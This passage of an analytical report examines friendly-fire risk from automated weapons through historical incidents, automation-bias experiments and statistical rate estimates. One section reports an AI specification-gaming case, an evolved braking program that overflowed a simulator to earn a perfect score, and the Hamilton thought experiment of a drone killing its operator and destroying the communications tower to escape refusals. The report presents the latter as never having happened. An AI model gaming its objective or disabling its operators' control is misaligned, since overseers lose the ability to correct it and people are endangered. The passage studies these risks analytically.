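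The third aircraft or ship usually listed is an American A-6 bomber that was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* in June 1996. The destroyer's Phalanx hit the plane, and both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer who ordered the gun to fire while the A-6 was still inside its engagement area. A human therefore decided when to shoot, but the gun selected the plane instead of the target. The case belongs in a count of how often an automatic gun selects a friendly craft when one is within its reach, but not in a count of shots that no human ordered.

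Two of the three incidents happened in exercises, where friendly ships and aircraft are close by and nobody is really attacking. A useful rate would require the time that Phalanx guns spent in automatic mode with friendly forces in range, or at least the number of times they fired, but no navy has published either figure. Dividing three incidents by the hundreds of guns in service would not give a useful rate, because most of those guns are switched off or on standby most of the time.

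### The gun at Lohatlha

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun went out of control during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground. It killed nine soldiers and wounded more than ten.

The official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, which press accounts traced to a small broken pin. An army spokesman had said at the time that the gun had apparently jammed before it began firing uncontrollably, and that the army assumed a mechanical problem. The first press reports raised the possibility of a computer fault, and some called the gun a robot. A computer fault was plausible because the model could take its aim automatically from a separate fire control unit.

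The mechanical explanation has better support because it came from investigators who could take the gun apart, while the software explanation was mostly inferred from the gun having software. But the defence force ran the inquiry itself, and outsiders have had little chance to check it.

If a pin broke, Lohatlha was a mechanical accident in which nothing selected the victims as targets, and it could have happened with a powered gun that had no computer. It would then not belong in a count of autonomous engagements, although lists of killings by autonomous weapons often include it. It still shows how fast such a gun can do harm, since the soldiers near it had no time to stop it. Scharre warns that in the worst case an autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

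### Drones and uncrewed boats

Evidence from the newest systems is mostly about vehicles that got out of control rather than weapons that chose the wrong target. In August 2025 Reuters described two mishaps in US Navy tests of uncrewed boats. Off California, a software fault stopped one boat, and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, an uncrewed boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued. Reuters attributed the problems to both software failures and human error. The boats did not fire at anything, so these cases are evidence of how reliably such craft steer and communicate, but not of how well they identify targets.

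Failures of remote control should be counted separately. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a large Russian combat drone, an S-70, over eastern Ukraine, apparently because its operators had lost control of it and did not want it to land in enemy hands. The drone was a danger to its own side, probably because the link to its operators had failed. A weapon that needs no link avoids this failure, but its operators have no way to call it back.

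The same distinction applies to the drone war in Ukraine, where most strike drones still have a pilot. When jamming by a pilot's own side brings a drone down on friendly positions, or a pilot mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, no machine has selected a target. On some newer drones, the pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone into it over the last few hundred metres, even if the signal drops. If the software loses the marked vehicle and locks onto a friendly one nearby, the error is autonomous, but the wreckage may look the same as after a pilot's mistake. Neither side has published a count of such cases, or of the flights in which the software took over.

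Exercises and proving grounds could supply evidence that the war does not, since testers know where every friendly vehicle was and can replay the data. So far the public has mostly heard about tests when something went wrong and a journalist found out. Outsiders cannot calculate a mishap rate from these reports because they don't know how many tests went well.

### Why nobody can state one rate

| System | What went wrong | Harm to own side | Denominator | Quality of evidence |
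|---|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine torpedoes, 1941–45 | Steering failed and the torpedo circled | 2 submarines sunk, at least 30 circular runs | 14,748 torpedoes | Good for the *Tang*, fair for the *Tullibee*, weak for the count of runs |
| German acoustic torpedoes, 1943–45 | Torpedo homed on the submarine that fired it | Perhaps 2 submarines sunk | Unknown | Weak, inferred from missing boats |
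| US sea mines, 1942 | Captains lacked directions around a minefield | 2 ships sunk | Unknown | Good |
| US landmines, 1991 | No confirmed failure | None confirmed, 142 casualties from unidentified mines or munitions | 117,634 mines | Poor, many records missing |
| US submunitions, 1991 | Duds exploded later | At least 25 killed | Rounds fired not recorded | Good as a minimum |
| Phalanx, 1989 and 1991 | Gun fired at wreckage and at chaff | 1 killed, 1 wounded, 1 ship damaged | Unknown | Fair |
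| Phalanx, 1996 | Officer ordered fire too early and the gun hit the towing aircraft | 1 aircraft lost | Unknown | Fair |
| Oerlikon gun, 2007 | Probably mechanical | 9 killed, more than 10 wounded | Unknown | Disputed |
| US uncrewed boats, 2025 | Software and human error | 1 boat capsized, 2 collided | Unknown | Press reports |

Only the rows for torpedoes and landmines have a denominator, and combining them into a single rate is misleading. Together they cover 132,382 weapons that acted on their own and two confirmed disasters, or about one in 66,000. That is one-ninth of the rate for torpedoes alone, but only because the total includes a large number of mines that aircraft dropped far from any American.

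Per-weapon rates are also not directly comparable, because weapons endanger their users for very different lengths of time. A torpedo is dangerous to its user for a minute or so, a mine for hours or years, and a gun in automatic mode for as long as the crew leaves it on. A fairer comparison would count only the time when friends were within reach, but nobody recorded it.

Changing which failures are included would change the total as much as better data would. Submunitions account for most of the known deaths on land in the table, but they never select a target. Excluding submunitions, Lohatlha and the A-6 leaves one person killed by an automatic gun, two submarines whose torpedoes were mostly blind, two ships that sailed into a minefield and two missing German boats. The cases in which a weapon sensed a target for itself and hit its own side are so few and so different that each could reasonably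 be its own class.

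## Does the record of human error carry over to autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons have hit their own side too rarely, and in too many different ways, for those cases alone to support a forecast. The record of human friendly fire is much larger, but it helps only if the same things would go wrong without a person deciding each shot. Many of them would, for example when nobody has reported where a friendly patrol is. An autonomous weapon is then about as dangerous to the patrol as a pilot is. The human record is a poorer guide to how much harm one mistake can do, because a machine may repeat an error for hours, and many copies may make it at once. It contains no evidence about weapons that pursue the wrong goal.

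### What changes when nobody decides each shot

| Cause of friendly fire | Likely effect of removing the human decision |
|---|---|
| Fatigue and fear | Shrinks |
| Expectation of an enemy | Stays, but moves from the shooter to the people who design and set up the weapon |
| Missing information on friendly positions | Stays, and grows if the weapon is out of contact |
| Faulty IFF | Faults stay as common, but more of them end in a shot |
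| Ambiguous sensor data | Shrinks in familiar conditions and grows in unfamiliar ones |
| Poor coordination between units | Stays, and probably grows while the weapon is new |

Fatigue and fear are the easiest causes of error to judge, since machines have neither. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* relays an argument by Larry Lewis, an American analyst of military operations, that an uncrewed weapon could also hold its fire or move closer to check a target, because no one dies if it is lost. The benefit has limits. Tired people will still draw the engagement zones, and a gun that guards a ship cannot wait, because the ship's crew is still at risk. Gadsden and Outteridge describe a close study of ten incidents in which only 9 of the 200 contributing factors were physical or physiological.

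Expectation is harder to remove as a cause of error. Near Basra in March 2003, two American A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a column of vehicles and wondered whether they were panels marking friendly forces. According to a report by Lewis for CNA (2018), an American military research centre, a controller told the pilots that the vehicles were well clear of friendly forces, so they decided that the objects were rockets, the kind of target they expected. They attacked, killing one British soldier and wounding four.

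Software that could recognise the panel might not have fired, whatever the controller believed. But designers build expectations into software when they choose the criteria for a threat, or when they train a classifier on pictures in which nearly every tank of a given type is hostile. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. A wrong criterion stays in the weapon until somebody changes the software, while a pilot can drop a wrong expectation after one radio message.

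Missing information about friendly positions would mislead a machine much as it misleads a person. At Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, one company of US Marines called for air support without knowing that another had crossed a bridge to the north. The A-10 pilots were told that no friendly forces were beyond the bridge. They made at least eight attacks there, and CNA attributes at least ten Marine deaths to American fire. An autonomous aircraft given the same engagement zone would probably have attacked the same men.

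Automatic position reports could make this cause rarer, but only if the weapon uses them. According to CNA, an American radar plane was tracking Lieutenant White's F/A-18 as friendly before a Patriot shot it down, but the Patriot system never matched that track with the unknown object on its own screen. Jamming can also cut off the reports. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues in a 2026 policy paper that the military case for autonomy is strongest in jammed areas, because a weapon there can keep working without its operators. But a weapon that is cut off by jamming also cannot learn that a friendly unit has moved.

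Removing the human decision does not repair a broken IFF transponder or interrogator, and it removes people who might notice that something is wrong. After Kuwaiti forces shot down three F-15Es in March 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) asked whether all three jets failed to answer or whether the fault lay with the shooter's crew or software. If one transponder in a hundred fails, three would fail together about once in a million times, unless they shared a cause such as the same wrong code. A problem on the shooter's side therefore seems more likely, though no published finding confirms it. An autonomous weapon with a faulty receiver would get no valid reply from any friend it met.

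Human accuracy on ambiguous sensor data is a lower benchmark for software than one might expect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin 2026), 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, sorted pictures of aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. They got 77 per cent right in practice rounds, with no time limit and feedback after each picture. Software can do much better on pictures like those it was trained on, but much worse on others. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for spotting missiles. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor at a different angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence.

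The best evidence on coordination comes from remotely piloted drones. Lewis found that in Afghanistan they caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of crewed aircraft, despite their good cameras and precise weapons. He blamed a complicated command structure and poor sharing of information. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, analysts watching a drone's video reported children in a convoy, but the ground troops who decided on the attack never heard about them. The strike caused 23 civilian casualties. The comparison with friendly fire by autonomous weapons is indirect, because people made every decision in these cases and the victims were civilians. Lewis also limits the finding to that period and setting. But it shows that a weapon with better sensors can do worse if forces integrate it poorly into their organisation.

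### Errors before the trigger and errors at it

The case for using the human record is that most of these causes arise before anyone decides to fire. Failures of communication, planning and procedure are the main causes in the ten-incident study, and nearly all of them would also affect a machine. If so, the rate at which people have hit their own side is a reasonable starting estimate for a machine that does the same job in the same force.

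This argument is weak because the record mostly contains errors that nobody caught in time. Suppose planning errors put friendly troops in danger 1,000 times, and the people holding the weapons notice 900 of them. The other 100 become incidents, and investigators trace them to planning errors. If a machine noticed only 500, there would be five times as many incidents, and investigators would list the same cause. Errors made before the weapon is used will therefore persist with autonomous weapons, but the rate of incidents depends on how well the person or machine controlling the weapon catches them.

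Lewis thinks people are often bad at this last check. In his CNA report, he points out that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers whose post had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures moving rocks on a nearby ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. A commander approved an attack in self-defence, but the figures were girls cutting grass with sickles.

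Lewis argues that safeguards work better if they come earlier. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan spent more time before operations learning what normal civilian activity looked like. It also placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the mission or increase in the force's own losses. Lewis attributes this largely to soldiers having fewer decisions to make under pressure. He lists similar opportunities before the F/A-18 shootdown. Planners could have set safe corridors for returning aircraft, and the radar plane's crew could have worked with the battery to build a shared picture of the aircraft in the area.

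Lewis's examples leave little doubt that people make serious errors when deciding whether to fire. They do not show that a machine would make fewer in the same position, and in the F/A-18 case the Patriot system made the first misclassification. The decline in Afghanistan also followed several changes at once, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Friendly fire also became less of a problem after 2003. Lewis credits better identification equipment, training and procedures, but the end of high-intensity fighting must also have helped.

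People firing weapons have also stopped attacks. In Uruzgan, the helicopter crews ceased fire when they saw people in bright clothing, which suggested that women were present. The A-10 pilots near Basra saw red smoke, a signal to cease fire, and then heard a British unit on the radio. A machine could learn to recognise red smoke, but someone would have to think of that beforehand.

Lewis wants to spread human judgement over the whole process of choosing and attacking targets rather than leave the decision to machines. He suggests introducing autonomous weapons first in settings where civilians are rare, such as air defence. That order makes sense for protecting civilians but, as he partly acknowledges, it is nearly backwards for preventing friendly fire, because air defence has produced the clearest cases of automated systems mistaking friends for enemies.

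### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

Supervised operation depends on someone noticing the machine's error in time. Several experiments have tested how well people do this.

Some experiments gave participants an imperfect identification aid. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes one in which a blue light marked a figure as a soldier and a red light marked a terrorist, and the researchers varied the aid's reliability. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises three Canadian experiments on the same problem. Users' trust did not necessarily match the aid's reliability, but it still guided how much they relied on it. They relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the other information it showed.

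A stated reliability can mislead. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a threat detector that is 62 per cent reliable and notes that earlier research put the threshold for a useful aid at about 70 per cent. In 100 trials with ten real threats, the detector catches eight threats, misses two, and raises 36 false alarms, so only 8 of its 44 alarms, or 18 per cent, are real. A device that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right in 90 of the 100 trials and so count as far more reliable. The relevant figure for friendly fire is how often a "hostile" label is wrong when most objects in range are friends.

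The largest experiment, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

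Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew somewhat more and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The advice was often right, so a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. The participants also did little better than guessing, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who does that poorly has good reason to listen to almost any adviser who claims to have trained for the job.

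The later study with West Point cadets measured mistakes more directly. Kahn and her colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also under 26 and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
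| Switched to a wrong AI answer, adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8% (95% interval 4–12%) | 18% (15–21%) |

The cadets were clearly less easily misled than the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may be the reason, but accept they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar.

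The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is probably inflated. If accurate, it would make distrust of machines a far bigger problem than excessive trust. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer. Anyone who was right, received correct advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected it.

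Even the cadets' 8 per cent understates how often a human check fails, because it leaves out people who had already made the same mistake as the machine. If the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time before the advice, as in practice, then 23 per cent began with the wrong answer. Together with those who switched to it, they would have let through roughly three in ten wrong identifications. This figure is crude and comes from a game with nothing at stake, but it suggests that a human check can miss many errors and still be well worth having.

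A real supervisor would probably do worse than the participants, who made up their own minds before seeing the advice. An air defence crew sees the machine's label first. The experiment tested whether people would act on bad advice, not whether they would fail to intervene, which is the dangerous mistake with a supervised weapon because it fires unless someone stops it. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The supervisor of a very reliable weapon may therefore be the least prepared for its rare mistakes.

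More time does not guarantee a better check either. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before most autonomous attacks, because it fears that supervisors will otherwise approve whatever the machine proposes. But the Patriot crew had about a minute and still shot down the Tornado. A five-second minimum would prevent the hastiest approvals, but a supervisor also needs independent information to check the machine's proposal against.

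Human control can also depend on the system's classification of the target, which may itself be wrong. Brookings reports that the US Army's manual now allows Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Crews usually engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, which is sensible given how little time those missiles leave to respond. But both jets that Patriot shot down in 2003 appeared on the screen as ballistic or anti-radiation missiles, so the rule for aircraft would not have protected them.

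### The damage before a person can intervene

Scharre accepts that people make mistakes and that an autonomous weapon might make fewer. But he thinks the damage a failing weapon can do before a human stops it matters more.

He illustrates this with two weapons that home in on radar transmissions. HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its user has chosen. Harpy, an Israeli drone that crashes into its target, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same fault and accepted friendly radars as targets, the chance of error for each friendly radar they detected would be the same, but Harpy would probably detect many more because it searches for over 30 times as long. A reusable drone with several missiles could attack one friendly radar after another.

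An error rate from the human record could therefore be correct for each decision and still badly underestimate the harm from each launch. This is the strongest reason not to apply the human record unchanged to autonomous weapons. Human errors can also continue uncorrected. The attacks at Nasiriyah went on for about 20 minutes, until someone realised that the targets might be friendly. The pilots had a radio, and an autonomous weapon with a working link and a recall command would have a similar safeguard, but Harpy may have no way to receive a recall once it is in the air.

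Scharre also credits the Patriot crews of 2003 with preventing many more shootdowns beyond the two that occurred. The evidence supports this fairly well. Crews dismissed many false missile tracks, and Scharre notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. But the precautions commanders took after the Tornado loss did not prevent the F/A-18 shootdown ten days later.

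Different people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, whereas identical copies of a program would. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. When they crossed the International Date Line, a fault that nobody had found in testing made all their computers fail.

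Such shared faults are an older problem than Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) suggests. It presents them as a new danger and describes the Tornado shootdown as a failure in a single battery. But Patriot's missile criteria were part of its software, so other batteries could have made the same error if a friendly jet had approached them in the same way. People can share a fault too, as on Kiska in 1943, when thousands of soldiers landed in the false belief that Japanese troops were waiting for them. Still, a human error usually spreads only to the people who received the bad briefing, while a software fault reaches every unit that has the weapon.

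An enemy who learns how a weapon chooses targets can try to exploit it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe two ways of attacking a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition. An enemy can show it an input built to produce a confident wrong answer, or corrupt the data it learns from. Training could make the network less vulnerable to the first attack, but they knew of no complete solution.

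Military tests show that the idea works at least for hiding. Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts how engineers spent six days training a robot to detect US Marines and then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. But making a weapon miss an enemy is easier than making it attack a friend. The nearest precedent for attacking a friend was an accident in 1991, when the *Jarrett*'s automatic gun fired at the *Missouri*'s decoys and hit the battleship. An enemy could try to produce the same result on purpose, for example by placing decoys among friendly forces.

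People fall for tricks too, as American gunners did in 1945 when German tanks timed their fire to look like an American barrage. The gunners could resume firing as soon as they learned the truth. Correcting a fleet of autonomous weapons might take a software update, and until then the same trick could work on every weapon in it.

ARI argues that learned classifiers fail differently from older automated weapons. Engineers write the rules of a system like Patriot and can usually trace why it gave a certain output. A neural network learns its own rules from examples, and its accuracy can fall without warning when conditions change. As a hypothetical example, ARI suggests that a model trained on aerial pictures of Houston would do poorly over Russia or Germany. Simpson's missile-spotting program did fail when conditions changed.

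The published failures are a poor guide to the size of the problem today. Scharre's example of networks that confidently recognised animals in what looked like static comes from research of 2014 and 2015, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. A force would need to test its current classifier on its own and its allies' vehicles, including damaged, muddy and captured ones. Unusual friendly vehicles are likely to be the hardest cases. In an invented example in Small Wars Journal, a classifier labels an ally's Soviet-designed T-72 tank hostile with 89 per cent confidence, and coalitions have used such tanks before.

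Older systems also failed in unfamiliar conditions, so learning systems differ from them in degree. Programmers wrote Patriot's rules, but Raytheon's trainer still could not reproduce the ghost tracks in Kuwait. With a learning system, even the designers may be unable to say in advance which new conditions will cause trouble, so it is harder to judge whether a past error rate still applies.

### Mistaken identity and wrong objectives

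In the cases discussed so far, the weapon targets enemies but hits a friend by mistake. A weapon could also harm its own side because its designers accidentally trained it to pursue the wrong objective. It might correctly identify a friendly vehicle and destroy it anyway because doing so helps achieve that objective.

One way to tell a misidentification from a wrong objective is to ask whether perfect identification would have prevented the harm. It would have saved the Tornado, and it would have saved a German submarine from its own acoustic torpedo. A weapon with the wrong objective would be just as dangerous with perfect identification, and perhaps more dangerous, because it could locate its own side exactly.

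The closest case in the friendly fire record is the death on the *Iwo Jima* in 1989. Better identification would not have prevented it, because the *El Paso*'s Phalanx gun correctly identified the wreckage it fired at. But the gun was following a fixed rule that did not account for what lay beyond the target, and it had not learned any goal of its own, so the failure is better described as an incomplete safety rule.

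The record therefore contains no clear example of a weapon pursuing a wrong objective, but almost none of the weapons in it could have done so, because torpedoes, mines and automatic guns follow fixed mechanisms or rules. The absence of cases, even across many wars, cannot put an upper limit on the risk from weapons that learn how to reach a goal.

Evidence that such failures are possible comes from other fields. Horowitz and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes learn behaviour that their designers did not intend, and cite cases collected by Lehman and colleagues. In one, a researcher used simulated evolution to develop a program for braking aircraft as they land. The program applied a braking force so large that it overflowed the simulator's memory and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentleness. The same force would have destroyed a real aircraft. The program satisfied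 the stated measure in a way that defeated its purpose, which is a different kind of failure from confusing one object with another.

The best-known military example is a story about a simulation that never took place. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a conference in London in May 2023. In his account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying missile sites but needed an operator's permission to attack. When the operator refused, the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

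News outlets around the world reported the story as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the Royal Aeronautical Society, which had hosted the conference, that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He added that the Air Force had never run the experiment and did not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The story illustrates how a badly chosen objective could turn a weapon against its own side, but it should not be counted as an incident, even a simulated one.

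If a real case occurred, investigators could easily mistake it for ordinary friendly fire, because a destroyed friendly vehicle looks the same either way. They would need the weapon's records to find out whether it had labelled the vehicle as hostile before attacking.

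## How can the record be turned into a probability?

Ordinary statistics can turn the record into a probability, but the result depends mostly on choices made before any calculation, such as the unit of exposure. The two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 give a chance of about 1 in 5 per engagement, but about 1 in 16,000 per friendly sortie. Tests can improve the estimate for a particular weapon. But to show by testing alone that a weapon attacks fewer than one friend in 10,000, a force needs about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. Even then, it would learn little about faults that appear only in conditions the testers left out.

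### The outcome and the class

Suppose a force is about to field a new air defence system that can fire by itself. The force expects a campaign with 20,000 friendly sorties and 100 enemy missiles, and it wants to know the probability that the system will shoot down at least one friendly aircraft.

The outcome is now defined fairly precisely. It covers one campaign and includes the loss of an aircraft whose crew survived but excludes near misses like the *Gettysburg*'s second shot. A force that also worried about near misses would have to count them in the record.

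The force could start with American Patriot batteries in 2003 as its reference class. Hawley offers some support for this choice in Armed Forces Journal, where he argued that Patriot had come to resemble the Army's future systems more than the other weapons the Army owned in 2011. But he meant the demands on crews, so his argument is weaker for a weapon that has no crew watching it.

### Two rates from two shootdowns

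Two friendly jets in 11 engagements is a raw rate of 18 per cent, but 11 engagements are too few to estimate the underlying rate precisely, so the force also needs a range of plausible rates.

One standard method is to represent what is known about the rate with a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values between 0 and 100 per cent. Two numbers set its shape, and they behave like counts of the two possible results. Before seeing any data, a statistician can start with half a count of each, which is called the Jeffreys prior and adds very little information. Then the real counts go on top. Two friendly targets make the first number 2.5, and nine enemy missiles make the second 9.5. The mean is 2.5 divided by 12, or 21 per cent, and the middle 95 per cent of the curve runs from 4 to 47 per cent. (In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.025, 2.5, 9.5) gives the lower end, and 0.975 in place of 0.025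 gives the upper.)

The choice of prior matters a little with so few cases. Another common prior, which starts with one full count of each result, raises the mean to 23 per cent and moves the interval to 5–48 per cent. One fewer shootdown would have changed the estimate more, lowering the Jeffreys mean to 12.5 per cent.

The same method works for the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew.

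| Exposure | Data | Mean | 95% interval | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2 in 11 | 21%, or 1 in 5 | 4% to 47% | When a battery fires, how likely is the target to be a friend? |
| Friendly sortie | 2 in 41,000 | 0.006%, or 1 in 16,400 | 1 in 99,000 to 1 in 6,400 | When a friendly aircraft flies, how likely is a Patriot to shoot it down? |

The first mean is about 3,400 times the second. Both are correct, but they lead to very different forecasts. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly jets for every nine enemy missiles. A planner who expects 100 missiles will predict 22 friendly losses using that ratio, but only about one using the sortie rate.

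The sortie rate is the better basis. A battery can hit a friendly aircraft only if one is flying, whereas extra enemy missiles mainly add correct shots to the denominator. More missiles probably lead to some more mistakes, because crews under attack are quicker to fire, but the increase is unlikely to be proportional.

To estimate the probability of at least one loss, the force has to average over all the rates consistent with the data. For 20,000 sorties, this gives 1 minus (41,000 / 61,000) to the power 2.5, or 63 per cent. The probability would be 18 per cent if the rate were at the low end of the interval and 96 per cent if it were at the high end. From two events, the force can therefore forecast that a friendly loss is more likely than not, but it can hardly be more exact.

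### A war studied because of its failures

These calculations don't account for the fact that the 2003 campaign wasn't picked at random. People know so much about it because of the shootdowns, which, according to Armed Forces Journal, "opened the door for a unique look" at how people performed with Patriot. If both jets had landed safely, the campaign would probably not be anyone's first choice of evidence.

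The size of this bias depends on how analysts choose their cases. Suppose they study a campaign only if it has at least one shootdown. If all campaigns average 1.6 shootdowns, the studied ones will average 2, because those with none are excluded. The corrected rate is then 1.6 in 41,000, or about 1 in 26,000, which is a fifth lower than the raw rate. If the record contained only one shootdown, the same correction would reduce the best estimate to zero, because one is the fewest a studied campaign can have.

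A better remedy is to define the class before looking at the results, for example as every wartime deployment of Patriot, including those with no friendly fire. If a second campaign had as many sorties and no friendly fire shootdowns, the mean estimate would fall from 1 in 16,400 to about 1 in 33,000. But a deployment with no friendly fire belongs in the class only if the batteries were free to fire, so the 1991 Gulf War, with its very restrictive firing rules, is weaker evidence about a system with looser rules.

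The same point applies within the 2003 campaign, where it raises the estimate. The 41,000 sorties cover 30 days of flying, but after the F/A-18 was lost on 2 April, Patriot units could not fire without specific permission. If half of the sorties came after that restriction, the exposure was about 20,500 sorties and the raw rate doubles. Many of the remaining flights never came within range of a Patriot. These errors in the exposure are probably larger than the selection bias, so the true risk to an aircraft that flew near a Patriot was probably higher than 1 in 16,400.

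### Borrowing from other weapons

With so little data on Patriot, the force might also want to use data from other systems. In the Red Sea, American warships with the Aegis system fired missiles at about 110 targets, two of which were friendly jets. The simplest way to combine the two records is to add them, but that treats an Aegis engagement as being as informative as a Patriot one. If the new system is more like Patriot than Aegis, the force can count each Aegis engagement as a fraction of an engagement.

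| Weight of each Aegis engagement | Mean share of engagements that hit or targeted a friend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Patriot only) | 21% | 4–47% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 2–27% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 1–12% |
| 1 (full pooling) | 4% | 1–8% |

The mean falls by more than four-fifths from the top row to the bottom, although the data are the same. The last row has the narrowest interval only because its calculation assumes that the two systems have the same rate, so the narrowness does not show that the estimate is more reliable. The weight is a judgement about how similar the weapons are, and no statistical test on these data can determine it. Anyone who publishes such an estimate should therefore report it for several weights.

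Partial pooling assumes that each system has its own rate, but that the rates of similar systems scatter around a common average. It moves each system's estimate towards that average, and moves it furthest where the system's own record is short. In a simple version, the force adds imaginary engagements at the average rate to each record. The combined Patriot and Aegis average is 4 in 121, or 3.3 per cent. Adding 11 imaginary engagements at that rate lowers Patriot's estimate from 18 to 11 per cent, but raises Aegis's only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent.

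The number of imaginary engagements to add depends on how much the systems' true rates differ. With 30 systems, an analyst could estimate that variation from the scatter in their records. With two systems, the choice is again mostly a guess, and adding 110 engagements instead of 11 would lower Patriot's estimated rate to 5 per cent.

Pooling also does not fix a bad denominator. The Houthis fired far more than Iraq did, so a pooled share partly reflects how much each enemy fired. Pooling rates per friendly flight within range would make more sense, but nobody has published the number of such flights for either campaign. The two *Gettysburg* shots also came from the same false belief, and counting them as one event would lower the fully pooled figure to about 3 per cent.

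### Adjusting for what is different

The force now has to allow for how its new system differs from a 2003 Patriot battery. The new system might have better IFF and sensors, but it might also have no crew to notice a ghost track, and there might be more friendly drones in the sky.

Past incidents give a rough check on such adjustments. Working IFF would probably have saved the Tornado but not the F/A-18, so the record does not support a claim that better IFF alone will cut the risk by nine-tenths.

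An adjustment also adds uncertainty. Suppose the engineers' best guess is that the new system is about as dangerous per sortie as Patriot was, but they would not be surprised if it were five times safer or five times more dangerous. If their error is unrelated to the chance variation in the Patriot count, the combined range runs from roughly one loss in 200,000 sorties to one in 3,000. The probability of at least one loss in 20,000 sorties could then be anywhere from about 9 per cent to near certainty.

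That is a very wide range, but a single figure would hide how uncertain the estimate is. The engineers can get better evidence by testing their own system, since they can't add to the history of 2003.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose that when a friend comes within a weapon's reach, the weapon attacks it with probability *p*. If the encounters are independent, the chance of no mistakes in *n* encounters is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so a tester who has seen no mistakes in *n* encounters can say with 95 per cent confidence that the weapon's error rate is below 3/*n*.

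To show that a weapon's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 encounters without a mistake. A weapon that was no better than 1 in 10,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. If the weapon makes one mistake, the tester needs about 47,000 encounters, and if it makes two, about 63,000.

The force can add the test results to its earlier estimate. How much they change it depends on the weight given to the old record. Suppose, for simplicity, that each sortie in 2003 involved one encounter. With the Patriot data at full weight, 30,000 tests without a failure lower the mean estimate from 1 in 16,400 to about 1 in 28,000. At a tenth of the weight, the same tests bring it to about 1 in 49,000. A force that considers its new weapon very different from Patriot should rely less on Patriot's failures and more on its own tests, provided the tests are good.

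Independence is much harder to achieve than a large number of trials. Suppose the testers design 300 situations and repeat each one 100 times. If every repetition of a situation turns out the same way, they have effectively run 300 trials, and the bound is 1 in 100. A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but the simulated friends will behave as its programmers expect. In the Patriot and Aegis cases, the trouble began when a friend looked like something else.

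The tests must also include the people and organisations around the weapon. Armed Forces Journal recommends testing a system with its crew and in its planned organisation, because testing hardware alone gives a biased picture of performance. This is particularly relevant to friendly fire, because one of the most common causes of past incidents was a failure to pass on a boundary change. That failure doesn't occur on a range, where testers know the location of every friendly vehicle.

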